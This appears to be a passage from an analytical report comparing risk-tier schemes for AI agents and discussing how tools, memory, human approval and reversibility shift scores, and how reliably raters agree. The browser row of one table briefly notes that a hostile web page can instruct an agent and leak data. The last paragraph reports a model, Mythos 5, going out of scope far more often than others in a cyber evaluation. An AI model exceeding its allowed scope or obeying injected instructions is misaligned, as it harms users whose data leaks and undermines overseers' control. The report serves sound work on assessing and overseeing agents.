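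Liu and colleagues discuss software that Britain's National Health Service uses to listen to appointments. They say the service adopted it despite its high-risk features and that it has greatly improved efficiency. They acknowledge that a strict scheme might discourage such tools, but argue that identifying a risky feature early gives developers time to add safeguards.

The schemes disagree about the chat model because each leaves something out. None of Liu and colleagues' twelve dimensions measures how capable a model is, so a 2023 chatbot and a model with expert knowledge of pathogens would get the same score if both had the same memory, data and permissions. The Future of Life Institute's count reflects the difference in ability but not who can use the model.

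These schemes are also meant for different people. A hospital manager needs to know what could go wrong in the hospital, while a developer must consider everyone who might use its model. A low rating from the hospital's scheme is therefore little help in deciding whether the developer should release the model.

### A new tier for the same model

A company can move a system into a higher tier without retraining its model. Under Liu and colleagues' rubric, a chat assistant is medium risk if it handles only public information, remembers only the current conversation and serves one user at a time. Lifting any one of these limits would make it high risk.

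| Addition | Scores that rise to 3 | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| A browser that can act on other companies' websites | System reach and data egress paths | A hostile page can give the assistant instructions, and private data can leave |
| Memory that lasts between conversations | Persistence | A false or hostile note can affect later work |
| A standing goal, such as "keep our supply costs down", with nobody supervising | Temporal coupling and autonomy | The assistant starts new work by itself, and one mistake leads to another |

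The browser makes the biggest difference because, as IMDA points out, an agent with a computer and a browser can take any action a person could take with them, without needing a separate tool for each service. The case for memory is less convincing, because an assistant scores a 3 on the rubric even if it remembers only its user's preferred spelling.

Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula is similarly sensitive to human approval. One example is a purchasing agent with an impact of 7 and two tools, one that reads outside prices and one that makes irreversible payments. It scores 6.6, in the lowest tier, if a person approves every action, and 23.4, in the middle tier, if nobody reviews its actions.

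Supervision can also weaken while the software stays the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may have been watching the work instead of approving each step, so they probably gave up less control than the drop in approvals suggests.

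A tier is therefore valid only for a particular configuration. Liu and colleagues advise organisations to repeat the assessment after any change in an agent's tools, abilities or setting. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes a check that needs fewer resources and scores autonomy from the code that runs the agent, without running the agent. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose comparing an agent's instructions with the registered version and suspending the agent if they differ.

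A company can also lower a system's tier without changing the model. Zheng and colleagues say that ExxonMobil's data-repair system could switch from acting under supervision to only giving advice, without a new capability assessment. They treat a coding agent's changes as reversible if the agent saves them in version control, but they treat commands sent to a chemical plant as irreversible. Better records and backups can therefore make more autonomy acceptable.

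### What goes wrong when schemes add scores

An average can hide the few actions that matter most. Anthropic used its model Claude to rate 998,481 actions by agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of all the actions, but the share was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for very simple ones (87%). The overall figure therefore overstates human involvement in complex tasks.

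Adding also assumes that each property contributes the same risk regardless of the others. Anthropic rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy.

| Action | Risk | Autonomy | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that a computer system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 14.1 |

Adding the ratings ranks the routine checks higher, although almost nothing can go wrong with them. Multiplying the ratings puts the medical records first, which seems right because autonomy matters more when an error could do more damage. The ratings are Anthropic's, but Anthropic does not combine them this way.

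Multiplying the scores fails when a low score on one property doesn't reduce the danger from another. Human approval makes accidents less likely, but it doesn't help if the person approving wants to cause harm. Accidents and misuse therefore need separate assessments. Access, autonomy and reversibility matter most for accidents, while the risk of misuse depends more on the model's dangerous abilities and who can use them.

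Someone also has to choose the weights and cut-offs. Narayanan and Nagaraj say that an institution would need to calibrate the limit on T against its own data. Even with fixed weights, a small difference in judgement can change an agent's tier. One of their invented agents, which values collateral for loans, has an impact of 7 and scores 15.8. If the business manager rated its impact as 6, it would score 14 and drop to the lowest tier.

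Using the highest score avoids the choice of weights but makes false alarms more likely. If a rater had a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each of twelve dimensions, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Nearly half of all agents that deserved a lower tier would end up in the highest one.

### Whether raters agree and scores predict incidents

The evidence on how well assessors agree comes from ratings of related things, such as security controls, rather than complete risk tiers. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. Their scores matched exactly for 60% of the controls and were within one level for 96.7%. The paper treats this as stable enough for its own calculations, where small differences have little effect. But under Liu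 and colleagues' rule, a one-level difference on one dimension can move an agent from medium to high risk.

Raters also agree more on some categories than on others. In *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026), eight classifiers, some human and some language models, sorted the uses of AI in clinical trials. On average, 7.6 of the eight agreed on whether AI was a tool, but only 4.1 agreed on whether a person was "on the loop", meaning able to watch and intervene. The autonomy scales from Liu and colleagues and from Narayanan and Nagaraj both use that category, so the two scores may be least reliable where supervision is partial.

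Clear descriptions can produce much better agreement. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), raters placed software developers' statements about AI on a five-level autonomy scale and reached an agreement score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they were rating how much autonomy each developer would accept. Judging that from a statement is easier than judging an agent's real independence from its settings.

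Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret their rubric differently but do not report testing how often this happens. Zheng and colleagues leave the same question about their levels to future work.

None of the three combined schemes was published with a test against real incidents. Such a test would require scoring many agents before deployment, then comparing incident rates across tiers. The results could still mislead, because agents in high tiers get stronger safeguards, and if those safeguards worked, the riskiest agents might have the fewest incidents.

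The scores could also miss differences between models in the same set-up. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber evaluation, Mythos 5 went out of scope far more often than the six other models, but a scheme based only on access, approval and reversibility would have given all seven about the same score. An assessor should therefore score the set-up and also test how each model behaves in it.
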